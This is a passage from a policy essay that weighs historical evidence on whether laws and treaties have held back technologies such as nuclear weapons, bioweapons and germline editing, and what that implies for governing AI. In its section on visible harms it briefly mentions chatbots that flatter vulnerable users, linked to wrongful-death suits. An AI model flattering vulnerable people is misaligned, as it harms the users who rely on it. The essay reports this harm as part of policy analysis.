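Inspection failed badly at least once. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The war, which was fought over Kuwait, stopped the programme. The IAEA then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, but it still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Military force stopped both programmes, and the treaty contributed less than its membership record would suggest.

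### Alliances, cost and lack of interest

Many countries that could build nuclear weapons rely on an ally's for protection instead. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, with each restraining its own allies. On this view, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recorded a bargain that the superpowers would have enforced anyway.

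CSIS objects that the treaty outlived the Cold War by decades, but so did American alliances. It also points out that China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War ended. China and France are weak evidence, since they already had nuclear weapons and the treaty let them keep them. Argentina and Brazil are better evidence, but they had also ended military rule and settled much of their rivalry.

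Those alliances are now under strain while the treaty remains in force, which might eventually help to separate the two explanations. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, indicated in 2025 that they wanted nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. So far these governments want to share another ally's weapons rather than build their own. If American guarantees weaken further and capable members still don't start weapons programmes, that would be evidence that the treaty restrains them more than the alliances do. If several do start programmes, the alliances were probably the main restraint.

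Cost and lack of interest explain why many countries never built nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb in the 1960s, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force, after a long domestic debate about whether the weapons were worth the money. Most countries never planned to build one, so the treaty's effect on them is close to zero, and any estimate that credits the treaty for restraint by all its members will be too high.

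### Why successful deterrence is hard to see

Sanctions on countries that pursue nuclear weapons have mostly failed to stop programmes that were already running. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that this record is misleading because of which countries are sanctioned.

Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before starting a programme. If the threat is credible, countries with a lot to lose never start, so nobody imposes sanctions on them. Only isolated governments that sanctions can't hurt much go ahead, so the visible record contains only their cases.

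In an invented example, 20 governments consider building a bomb. Sixteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea. The other four are isolated and start programmes, and sanctions stop one of them. The observed success rate of sanctions is therefore 1 in 4. If all 16 dropped the idea because of the threat of sanctions, the true rate is 17 in 20.

But the 16 may have had other reasons for not going ahead. If ten of them would have lost interest anyway, then ten countries would have gone ahead without the threat, and it stopped seven of them. If all 16 would have lost interest, the rate goes back to 1 in 4. The visible evidence is the same in both cases, so the fact that nothing happened doesn't by itself show that the deterrent worked.

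Miller does better than this because his theory predicts when and where nuclear weapons programmes should disappear. The American threat of sanctions became credible only in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law and presidents began to use them. Programmes should therefore become rarer after that, mainly among countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection. He tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found support. Since the late 1970s, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued the bomb. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both started programmes while under American protection and gave them up under American pressure.

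Those two cases count against the idea that an alliance is enough by itself, but the alliance may still be part of the explanation. A country that depends on American troops has more to lose from American sanctions and less need for a bomb, so part of the apparent effect of sanctions may be due to American protection. The reviewers of Miller's later book, in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, were largely persuaded, and one of them, Julia MacDonald, called the case for sanctions "convincing".

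*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Many people expect otherwise because the skills and materials overlap. Miller's explanation is that the programmes attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. If this is right, inspection and sanctions partly depend on each other, since inspectors supply the evidence and sanctions threaten a penalty for what they find. The finding doesn't show how much each one adds by itself.

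### Nuclear power in the United States

People who think ordinary regulation can stop a technology often cite nuclear power. Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies passed up, attributes the lack of new nuclear plants in the United States between 1978 and 2023 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission, which was three years old in 1978, kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. Someone told in 1978 that this gap was coming might have guessed at a war or an economic collapse, but the rest of the economy kept growing.

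American utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, although reactors already under construction kept opening into the 1990s. Orders had therefore stopped before the event that people usually blame, the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to a wave of new rules. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

Demand had collapsed too. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year, and afterwards by less than half of that. Over ten years,

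$$1.07^{10} \approx 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.03^{10} \approx 1.3$$

so a utility that had been planning to double its capacity now needed to add only about a third. Utilities cancelled many coal plants in the same years, and no nuclear regulator had anything to do with those. High interest rates made things worse for reactors in particular, because they cost so much to build and take so long to earn anything.

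Costs were also rising, and regulation is more likely to have been a cause of this. A court ruled in 1971 that reactor licences needed full environmental reviews, and the safety rules changed repeatedly while plants were half built. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising the workforce, contributed more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation accounted for only part of this. They also found that workers at recent plants got far less done per hour than the industry had expected.

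That breakdown doesn't rule out regulation as the main cause, because it lists what the builders spent money on without explaining why they had to. If an inspector orders a change to a half-built plant, workers stand idle while engineers redraw the plans, and much of the added cost is recorded as supervision and low productivity. But badly managed projects have the same kinds of added costs.

France opened more than 50 reactors between 1977 and the end of the century, with a single state-owned utility that built a few standard designs. So the technology itself did not make a halt inevitable, and an American regulator did not stop nuclear power worldwide. But comparing France with the United States can't isolate the effect of regulation, because France also had little coal or gas and a government that was determined to build.

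Regulation was probably a minor cause of the fall in reactor orders during the 1970s and a larger cause of their failure to recover. The case is also an odd example of holding back a dangerous technology, because the commission's job was to make reactors safe, not to prevent them. Where utilities burned coal instead, the extra deaths from air pollution should be subtracted from the regulation's counterfactual value.

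### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that a modified bacterium might spread disease or cause cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.

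This case is unusually good evidence of cause and effect. The scientists could do the experiments, and many badly wanted to, but they stopped when asked and started again when the conditions allowed it. Neither cost nor lack of interest can explain that pause.

But the pause was short, and most research resumed within about a year. It was also voluntary, so only the later NIH rules count as governance under the definition used here. Those rules kept some experiments on hold for longer, until the NIH began to relax them in the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than people had feared. This also means the episode probably prevented little harm. Asilomar shows that a small community that depends on the same few funders can delay its own research. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can permanently stop a technology that has strong commercial or military demand.

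### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. No country openly has a programme today, but the history of the two largest programmes gives little evidence that the treaty is the reason.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The United States already had nuclear weapons, its generals doubted that biological weapons were militarily useful, and the government had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. An estimate of what would have happened without the convention would therefore still include the American renunciation.

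The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted what had happened.

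So the United States would have stopped even without the treaty, and the Soviet Union continued its programme despite it. Unlike the NPT, the convention has no inspectors. It may even have partly backfired in the Soviet case, since a treaty without inspections can make the countries that comply less alert to those that don't. There is no way to tell whether the Soviet programme would have been smaller without the convention.

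The Biological Weapons Convention may still have had an effect on other countries. It helps make biological weapons disreputable, and a government that wants them has to work in secret, which probably makes its programme smaller and less effective. But the weapons are also unpredictable and hard to use in battle, so most governments would have left them alone even without the convention.

### Human germline editing

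Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, so that the change passes to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child from the experiment was born later. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

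Dozens of countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and only three children are known to have been born this way. Editing an embryo takes far less money and equipment than building a nuclear weapon. Many fertility clinics and laboratories have the basic skills between them, so lack of ability can't explain why so few people have tried. The evidence that restraint held the technology back is therefore stronger here than it is for biological weapons.

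Two other things could explain the low number. Demand for embryo editing is limited, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and choose an unaffected one instead. The technique is also still unreliable. It can make unintended cuts or change only some of an embryo's cells, and a doctor who cares about patients or fears a lawsuit would hesitate to use it even where no law prohibited it.

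China's ethical guidelines had forbidden the practice since 2003, but they carried weak penalties and didn't stop He. China made it a crime only afterwards, in a law that took effect in 2021. No further births have come to light since his conviction. Tougher enforcement could explain that, but the scandal may also have deterred other doctors, or somebody may have done it again and kept quiet.

### Long lists of abandoned technologies

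Individual cases can't show how often restraint happens. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has tried to collect examples systematically, and summarised this work in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog. He describes the examples as candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that others at the time thought inevitable.

Edward Teller, the physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The Soviet Union also dropped an early computer network. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments considered or began, most ended without a bomb.

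How many of these are cases of governance? The essay groups its delays under six causes and its abandoned technologies under ten headings. By its own descriptions, a law, treaty or government ban was part of the reason in four of the 16. One of the four is a law that never existed: English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. (As an example of regulatory effect this is hard to beat on cost.)

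Some of the remaining three are doubtful. Verfassungsblog credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Southeast Asia in 1972, and the treaty banning weather warfare dates from 1977. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years, but the country was at peace for most of that time and had less use for them.

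For other technologies on the list, technical or economic explanations look stronger than the ones given. Electric cars had a large share of the American market around 1900, and the essay attributes their decline to a culture that saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the time stored very little energy for their weight, which would have made electric cars unsuitable for touring whatever people thought of them. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew. Hand weavers went without the flying shuttle, a device that sped up their looms, for some five thousand years, seemingly because nobody had thought of it.

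Maas anticipates part of this objection. He agrees that some projects ended because people thought them unworkable or too expensive, and says that the true motives can be difficult to establish. He also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a dropped technology would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it otherwise. Failures of arms control are better known than weapons that were planned but never built, so the list may well be too short.

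Both points are fair, but the main problem is that the list contains only cases where restraint happened, and making it longer wouldn't fix that. Estimating how often restraint succeeds also requires the cases where people had similar fears and built the technology anyway. If 30 dangerous technologies were abandoned, restraint would be normal if only 10 others were built, but the exception if 300 were. Heninger's examples have the same limitation, and he accepts that most technologies face no ban. One of his cases, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), also falls outside governance as defined here, because it is not generally illegal and, in his account, opposition from scientists and activists has held it back.

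The lists are still useful against a strong version of technological determinism, the view that every feasible and useful weapon gets built sooner or later. Even a few solid counterexamples count against that view, and South Korea and Taiwan are solid enough. But we can't use the lists to estimate the chance that the next attempt at restraint will work.

### How well the evidence supports each case

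The ranking below is by the strength of the evidence that governance was a cause, not by the size of the effect.

| Case | What happened | Best evidence for governance | Main rival explanation | Evidence that governance was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to late 1970s | Delay of months to a few years | Scientists who wanted to proceed waited for the rules | Scientists' own caution | Strong, for a short delay |
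| Nuclear weapons | Nine nuclear powers | Programmes ended under pressure; fewer dependent countries started | Alliances and lack of interest | Fairly strong, but of uncertain size |
| Germline editing | Three known births | Many could do it, and dozens of countries ban it | Embryo screening and unreliable technique | Moderate |
| US nuclear power | No new orders for decades | Changing rules raised costs | Falling demand for electricity | Moderate, as one cause of several |
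| Biological weapons | No open programmes | Secrecy makes programmes harder to run | Little military use | Weak |
| Most of Maas's other cases | Projects delayed or dropped | A law or treaty in a few of them | Cost and technical failure | Weak or untested |

A reasonable but very rough estimate seems to be that governance has led to two to six fewer nuclear powers. South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest cases, since both would probably have gone further without American pressure. Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions, is a weaker case because it was far from a working bomb. Iraq and Syria don't count, because it took force to stop them. The estimate also includes some countries that never started because they feared being caught or punished, though nobody can count those directly. It is at or below the bottom of the range that Kennedy's warning implies. Even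 two fewer nuclear powers would be a large achievement, given the harm that one more could do.

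## How far the historical cases apply to AI

Governance has probably kept two to six countries from building nuclear weapons, and American car safety rules have saved well over 110,000 lives. Neither figure applies directly to AI. Using the historical record to estimate the effect of an AI rule requires choosing past cases that resemble it, taking a starting estimate from how those cases turned out, and adjusting that estimate for the ways in which AI differs.

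### Choosing the reference class

The set of past cases is the *reference class*. Suppose an analyst finds ten serious attempts to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, and four of them worked. With so few cases, a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a short run of luck can't produce an estimate of 0 or 100 percent:

$$\frac{4+1}{10+2} \approx 0.42$$

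Choosing the ten cases is harder than doing the arithmetic. The starting estimate is close to zero if an AI agreement belongs with security treaties, for which Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect on average, but high if it belongs with seat belt and clean air rules.

It helps to choose historical cases that match the particular rule and harm, rather than AI as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI accidents should be compared with those of nuclear power, not with nuclear weapons. A badly run reactor mostly harms the country that built it, so countries had no reason to race each other to build unsafe ones. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI's military effects with those of electricity, which changed armies through its many uses. By the same reasoning,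 a testing law for medical AI should be compared with drug and car safety rules, and a ban on exporting models with controls on uranium and encryption.

A list of famous cases biases the estimate even when the cases come from the right reference class. Imagine 100 attempts at restraint, of which 20 succeeded. A writer who favors success stories lists 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures, and finds a success rate of 67 percent. Another, who favors cautionary tales, lists 2 successes and 40 failures, and finds 5 percent. We could correct the bias if we knew its size. In the first list, the odds of success are 2 to 1, but successes were eight times as likely as failures to be included (80 percent against 10). Dividing the odds by eight gives the true odds of 1 to 4. In practice nobody knows that factor, but a rough guess is better than assuming it is 1.

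One such list appears in Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You*, which draws lessons from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, calls these "curious examples", since a single businessman now dominates American spaceflight and the internet's openness also helped surveillance spread. It suggests weapons of mass destruction and public utilities instead. Those may be closer to AI, but they too were chosen because they went well.

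An analyst should also define success before counting cases. The same essay describes campaigns in the first half of the twentieth century to put aviation and atomic energy under international control, including plans for an international air force. The campaigns failed, but more modest oversight of both technologies survived, so they could count as two failures or two partial successes.

Another essay, *No True Scotland*, argues for "a permissive inclusion rule" that also admits evidence from premodern societies. More cases reduce the role of luck, and premodern cases show that technology can develop along more paths than we usually assume. But the rule has to admit failures as freely as successes. Many premodern societies also faced little competition from neighbours who had the technology they lacked, which may be the most important difference between them and AI developers.

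Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI risk has "no useful reference class", but they use the history of electricity, computers and the internet as a reference class when they forecast slow adoption of AI. The two positions are compatible because there are many records of how people adopt technologies and none of an AI catastrophe. We can learn something from past cases about how firms and governments respond to rules, but much less about how much danger those responses would remove.

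### Dafoe's argument from competition

The best modern case for technological determinism comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later led work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2015 paper he proposed a mechanism he calls *military–economic adaptationism*. It requires only that people make choices and that rivals punish some of those choices, whereas older determinists had written as if technology had a will of its own.

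The mechanism starts when one group uses a new technology to become richer or stronger. Other groups can ignore the technology for a while, but eventually they must adopt it or lose resources and territory to the group that did. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2025), Dafoe conceded the old objection that technology merely opens a door, but replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

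His main example is Japan's long restriction of firearms, a real choice to abstain that lasted only until a stronger power arrived. The Tokugawa rulers brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns, though farmers and hunters kept some. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and its commander promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years a new government had taken power and set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

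Dafoe's other example, Britain's electricity supply, is weaker because most of the national grid, which Parliament ordered in 1926, was running before the Second World War. He describes a patchwork of local power systems that suited British ideas of democracy and survived until that war made it too expensive.

How long a group can hold out against adopting a technology depends on how much faster the technology makes its rivals grow. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and only one adopts the technology. If that country grows 2 percentage points a year faster, its economy will be twice the size of the other's after about 35 years. If it grows 10 points faster, that takes about 7 years. So even if Dafoe is right, the mechanism can leave decades for governance when the advantage is small, but nobody has a reliable figure for the advantage from AI.

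Competitive pressure between states also varies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, so how fast they adopt it depends on how much they compete with each other. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although claims about national security still strongly influence domestic politics.

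Dafoe also argues that the main ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was likely to find what worked. If so, stopping one laboratory mostly changes who makes a discovery, while a rule that affects the supply of computing is more likely to change when it is made.

The historical cases suggest that a rule lasts if it binds rivals too, or if it leaves those who abstain better off. On Barrett's account, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did this, so competition pushed countries towards joining the treaty.

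### Governments helped to build AI

Historians who study inventions closely usually reject determinism. They find rival ideas, many dead ends and no guarantee that the bicycle or the aeroplane would look as it does. Dafoe thinks they and the determinists are both partly right because they work at different scales. A historian reading the minutes of a meeting sees a group making choices, while one comparing civilisations over centuries sees trends that no such group controlled.

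Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply the historians' view to AI in The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023). They argue against what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the law-lag narrative, in which technology advances faster than lawmakers can respond. Governments had been funding AI research, giving tax breaks to AI companies and writing national AI strategies for years before ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new research institutes. They read the European Union's AI Act the same way, because its stated aims included giving people the confidence to use AI and encouraging businesses to develop it.

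The unmanaged baseline for an AI law includes government support such as research grants, patents and defence contracts. A government that subsidises a technology can also slow it by spending less, without banning anything.

But the evidence fits Dafoe's account too. Governments paid for AI largely because they wanted to compete, as his mechanism predicts. Evidence that states pushed a technology forward doesn't show that they could have held it back. Governments' share of the work has also shrunk. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford's AI index tracked for 2022.

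A clear test would be a state that gave up a militarily valuable technology while its rivals kept it, but the historical record has few such cases. The United States renounced biological weapons, but its generals doubted they were useful. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes, but under pressure from an ally that protected them. Dafoe is more convincing on whether competing great powers can restrain themselves, while the historians are more convincing on whether law shapes how a technology develops once it exists.

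### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism for a different reason. They separate *invention* (a new method, such as the large language model) from *innovation* (a product built with it) and *diffusion* (the spread of its use through society). Invention can be fast while innovation and diffusion are slow. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise work.

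"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI, too, is being adopted slowly. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

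If benefits and risks both arrive through deployment, governments have time to act and many places to intervene. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the same pair, describes a long causal chain from better models to social effects, with points all along it where policy can change the outcome. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks already control several of these points. Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* makes a similar case for economic regulation. It compares the large cloud companies with railways that once carried 90 percent of America's coal, which led states and Congress to impose pricing rules on them.

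The 2024 survey is dated because AI use has grown since, but the broader economic picture had changed less by 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts their view of the labour market because growth was about average and American unemployment was below 5 percent.

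Governance causes some of the slowness in AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce the limits on how fast AI is adopted for dangerous uses. A baseline without those regulators would have faster adoption and perhaps more accidents like Epic's, so slow adoption is partly evidence that old rules already work on AI.

However, slow diffusion doesn't protect against people who want to do harm. The 2026 essay concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Slow diffusion also doesn't delay any damage that a model does during its developer's own tests. For these risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument, that defenders can also use AI and that societies can become more resilient. That may be right, but the history of electric motors isn't evidence for or against it. *AI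 is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection more generally, arguing that gradual impact doesn't imply continuity with past technologies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Having time to regulate helps only if regulators know what to do with it. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

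Dafoe describes two difficulties with steering technology in his 80,000 Hours interview. Early on, someone has to identify two workable paths and predict the consequences of each, and people are bad at both. Later, sunk costs make it hard to change course, as they did once American cities had spread out around the car.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the dilemma implies for timing. It defines a rule's value as the chance that the people writing it understand the problem, multiplied by the share of the harm they can still prevent.

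| When the rule arrives | Chance of understanding the problem | Share of harm still preventable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

Waiting for the middle period looks best, but if an early reporting law doubled the first figure to 0.4, acting early would be worth 0.36, more than waiting. This is a good argument for laws such as SB 53, whose disclosure rules could be valuable for what regulators learn from them, even if the rules prevent no harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat evidence gathering as a policy goal in its own right.

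The drafting of the EU's AI Act gives some support to doubts about rules that fix the details in advance. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by use and did not cover general-purpose AI. By 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, legislators were amending the draft to include it. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor still count most advances in generative AI as invention and see diffusion as a distant goal. That would place AI at the early end of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology's effects are hard to predict and detailed rules are most likely to miss their target.

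However, AI may not pass through the stages in order. Carmakers could add seat belts to the next year's models, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its targets as the science improved. But a developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall them, so the late stage for that decision begins on the day of release, before anyone has seen the effects.

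### Seven features that should move the estimate

The last column of this table shows whether each feature should make an estimate of governance's effect on AI higher or lower than it would be for a typical past attempt to restrain a technology.

| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | AI | Direction for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | A manageable number of producers | Nine governments | About nine companies, mostly American and Chinese | Up |
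| Concentration of supply | Ordinary chemical plants | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips from very few suppliers | Up |
| Ease of copying | Every tonne needs new production | Every bomb needs new material | Copying a released model costs almost nothing | Strongly down |
| Verifiability | Air samples reveal illegal production | Inspectors can measure material, but missed secret sites | Data centres are visible, but their work mostly isn't | Down |
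| Military value | Low | Very high | High, and mixed with civilian uses | Down |
| Speed of progress | Slow | Slow | Rivals catch up within months | Down |
| Visibility of harm | Ozone hole reported in 1985 | Obvious since Hiroshima | Clear for some accidents, disputed for diffuse harms | Varies by harm |

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers nine leading AI developers, and a regulator can deal with nine companies much more easily than with thousands. A manageable number of sources probably helped the Montreal Protocol too. But the AI companies are in rival countries, so no single government can bind them all. More than nine firms can also build a fairly powerful model, and that number is growing.

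The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Ali reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. That seems too strong for training the largest models, though it is fair for running an already trained model.

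The bottleneck also loosens with time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year (an assumed rate), then an ability that now takes $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in SB 53, would need about a thousandth as much after ten years:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{2^{10}} \approx 10^{23}$$

A fixed threshold would therefore keep covering the newest models, while models below it gained abilities that once required exceeding it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about monitoring data centres, which becomes less practical as training gets cheaper.

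**Copying** is the largest difference from the nuclear case. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but a downloaded model is already complete. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most in 2026. They compare AI with encryption, which the US government tried to restrict through export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, and the government eventually gave up most of the restrictions after court rulings and policy changes. Encryption is only one case, and a famous failure of regulation, but encryption code resembles a model file far more closely than uranium does. Copying matters less for rules about what developers must do before release, because nobody else should have the model yet.

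**Verification.** Scientists found the illegal production of CFC-11 by measuring the air, but no comparable measurement exists for AI. A large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily, but an inspector can't tell from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving adverts. Company safety practices are also hard to check. When a company in the Future of Life Institute's index reported no substantive testing for large-scale risks, outsiders had no direct way to tell whether it had skipped the testing or just hadn't published it.

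**Military value.** If AI resembles electricity, as Ding and Dafoe suggest, a country can't give up the military uses of AI without also giving up much of the civilian technology. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Even so, American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. But most of those bills concern how people use AI, and a rule on hiring software, for example, doesn't weaken an army.

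**Speed.** The Montreal Protocol was signed thirteen years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs. If rivals take six months to match a new AI capability, a rule that takes three years to write and enforce arrives after six of those cycles. Fast development weakens rules about particular capabilities more than it weakens a general duty to test and report, which applies to whatever developers build next.

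**Visible harm.** People blame the carmaker when a car's brakes fail, but researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this contrast and expect some uses of AI to resemble each case. Their 2025 guide notes that most observers did not expect the harm from chatbots that flatter vulnerable users, while widely predicted election manipulation had not materialised. The recent wrongful-death suits suggest that some chatbot harms are now visible enough to reach a court. A catastrophe would also be visible, but a rule adopted in response would come too late to prevent it.

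To apply such adjustments, it is easiest to work with odds. The starting estimate of 42 percent corresponds to odds of 5 to 7, or about 0.71. Suppose that the concentration of developers and chips doubles the odds of keeping a dangerous AI capability from spreading, easy copying divides them by four, and military value halves them. These factors are invented, but they follow the directions in the table:

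$$0.71 \times 2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.18$$

Odds of 0.18 correspond to a probability of about 15 percent. Copying and military value matter much less for a rule that only makes the leading developers test their models. Leaving out those two factors gives odds of 1.4, or a probability of about 59 percent, and using domestic safety rules as the reference class would raise it further.

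Giving every row of the table its own factor would be a mistake, because the rows are not independent. There are few leading developers partly because there are few chip suppliers, and rivals catch up quickly partly because models and methods are easy to copy. If the concentration of developers and of chips each doubled the odds separately, the first probability would rise from 15 to 26 percent, and most of that increase would come from counting the same advantage twice.

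## What AI rules and company commitments have measurably changed

A few AI rules have now been in place long enough for researchers to study them directly instead of relying on comparisons with rules on CFCs or car safety. Researchers have mostly measured intermediate outcomes, such as published audits or chip shipments that never arrived. The closest thing to a measured final outcome comes from a four-week ban, and it covers the ban's negative effects rather than the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

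### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it believed OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the chatbot. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had none, it is one of the closest things to an experiment in AI governance so far.

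*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers by comparing users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with users in Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4 percent of these users made a release on a given day. Three other measures of their activity didn't change significantly, and nothing changed for users who listed no organisation. The paper's main table reports tests of 16 effects of the ban, and only one is significant, about as many as chance would produce.

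A year later, the pair replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used difference-in-differences on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. The chance that an Italian user did any productive work on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points, from a base of about 23 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so the ban probably didn't reduce output on this measure by more than about 4 percent. But Italian users closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through.

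Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't easily spot, although they concede that it may just have distracted them.

Two problems make it hard to generalise from this result. First, the ban didn't fully cut Italians off from AI tools. Their searches for virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's location) jumped within days, and GitHub's own AI coding tool stayed available. Second, something else may have affected Italian programmers that week, although placebo tests on the previous week and on the week before Easter 2022 found no similar pattern.

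Programmers' output is a final outcome, but the authority was trying to protect privacy, which neither paper measured. On privacy there is only an intermediate outcome, which is that OpenAI addressed the authority's concerns within a month. The ban very likely caused that, because OpenAI had to satisfy the authority to restore its service.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law doesn't forbid using a tool that turns out to be biased.

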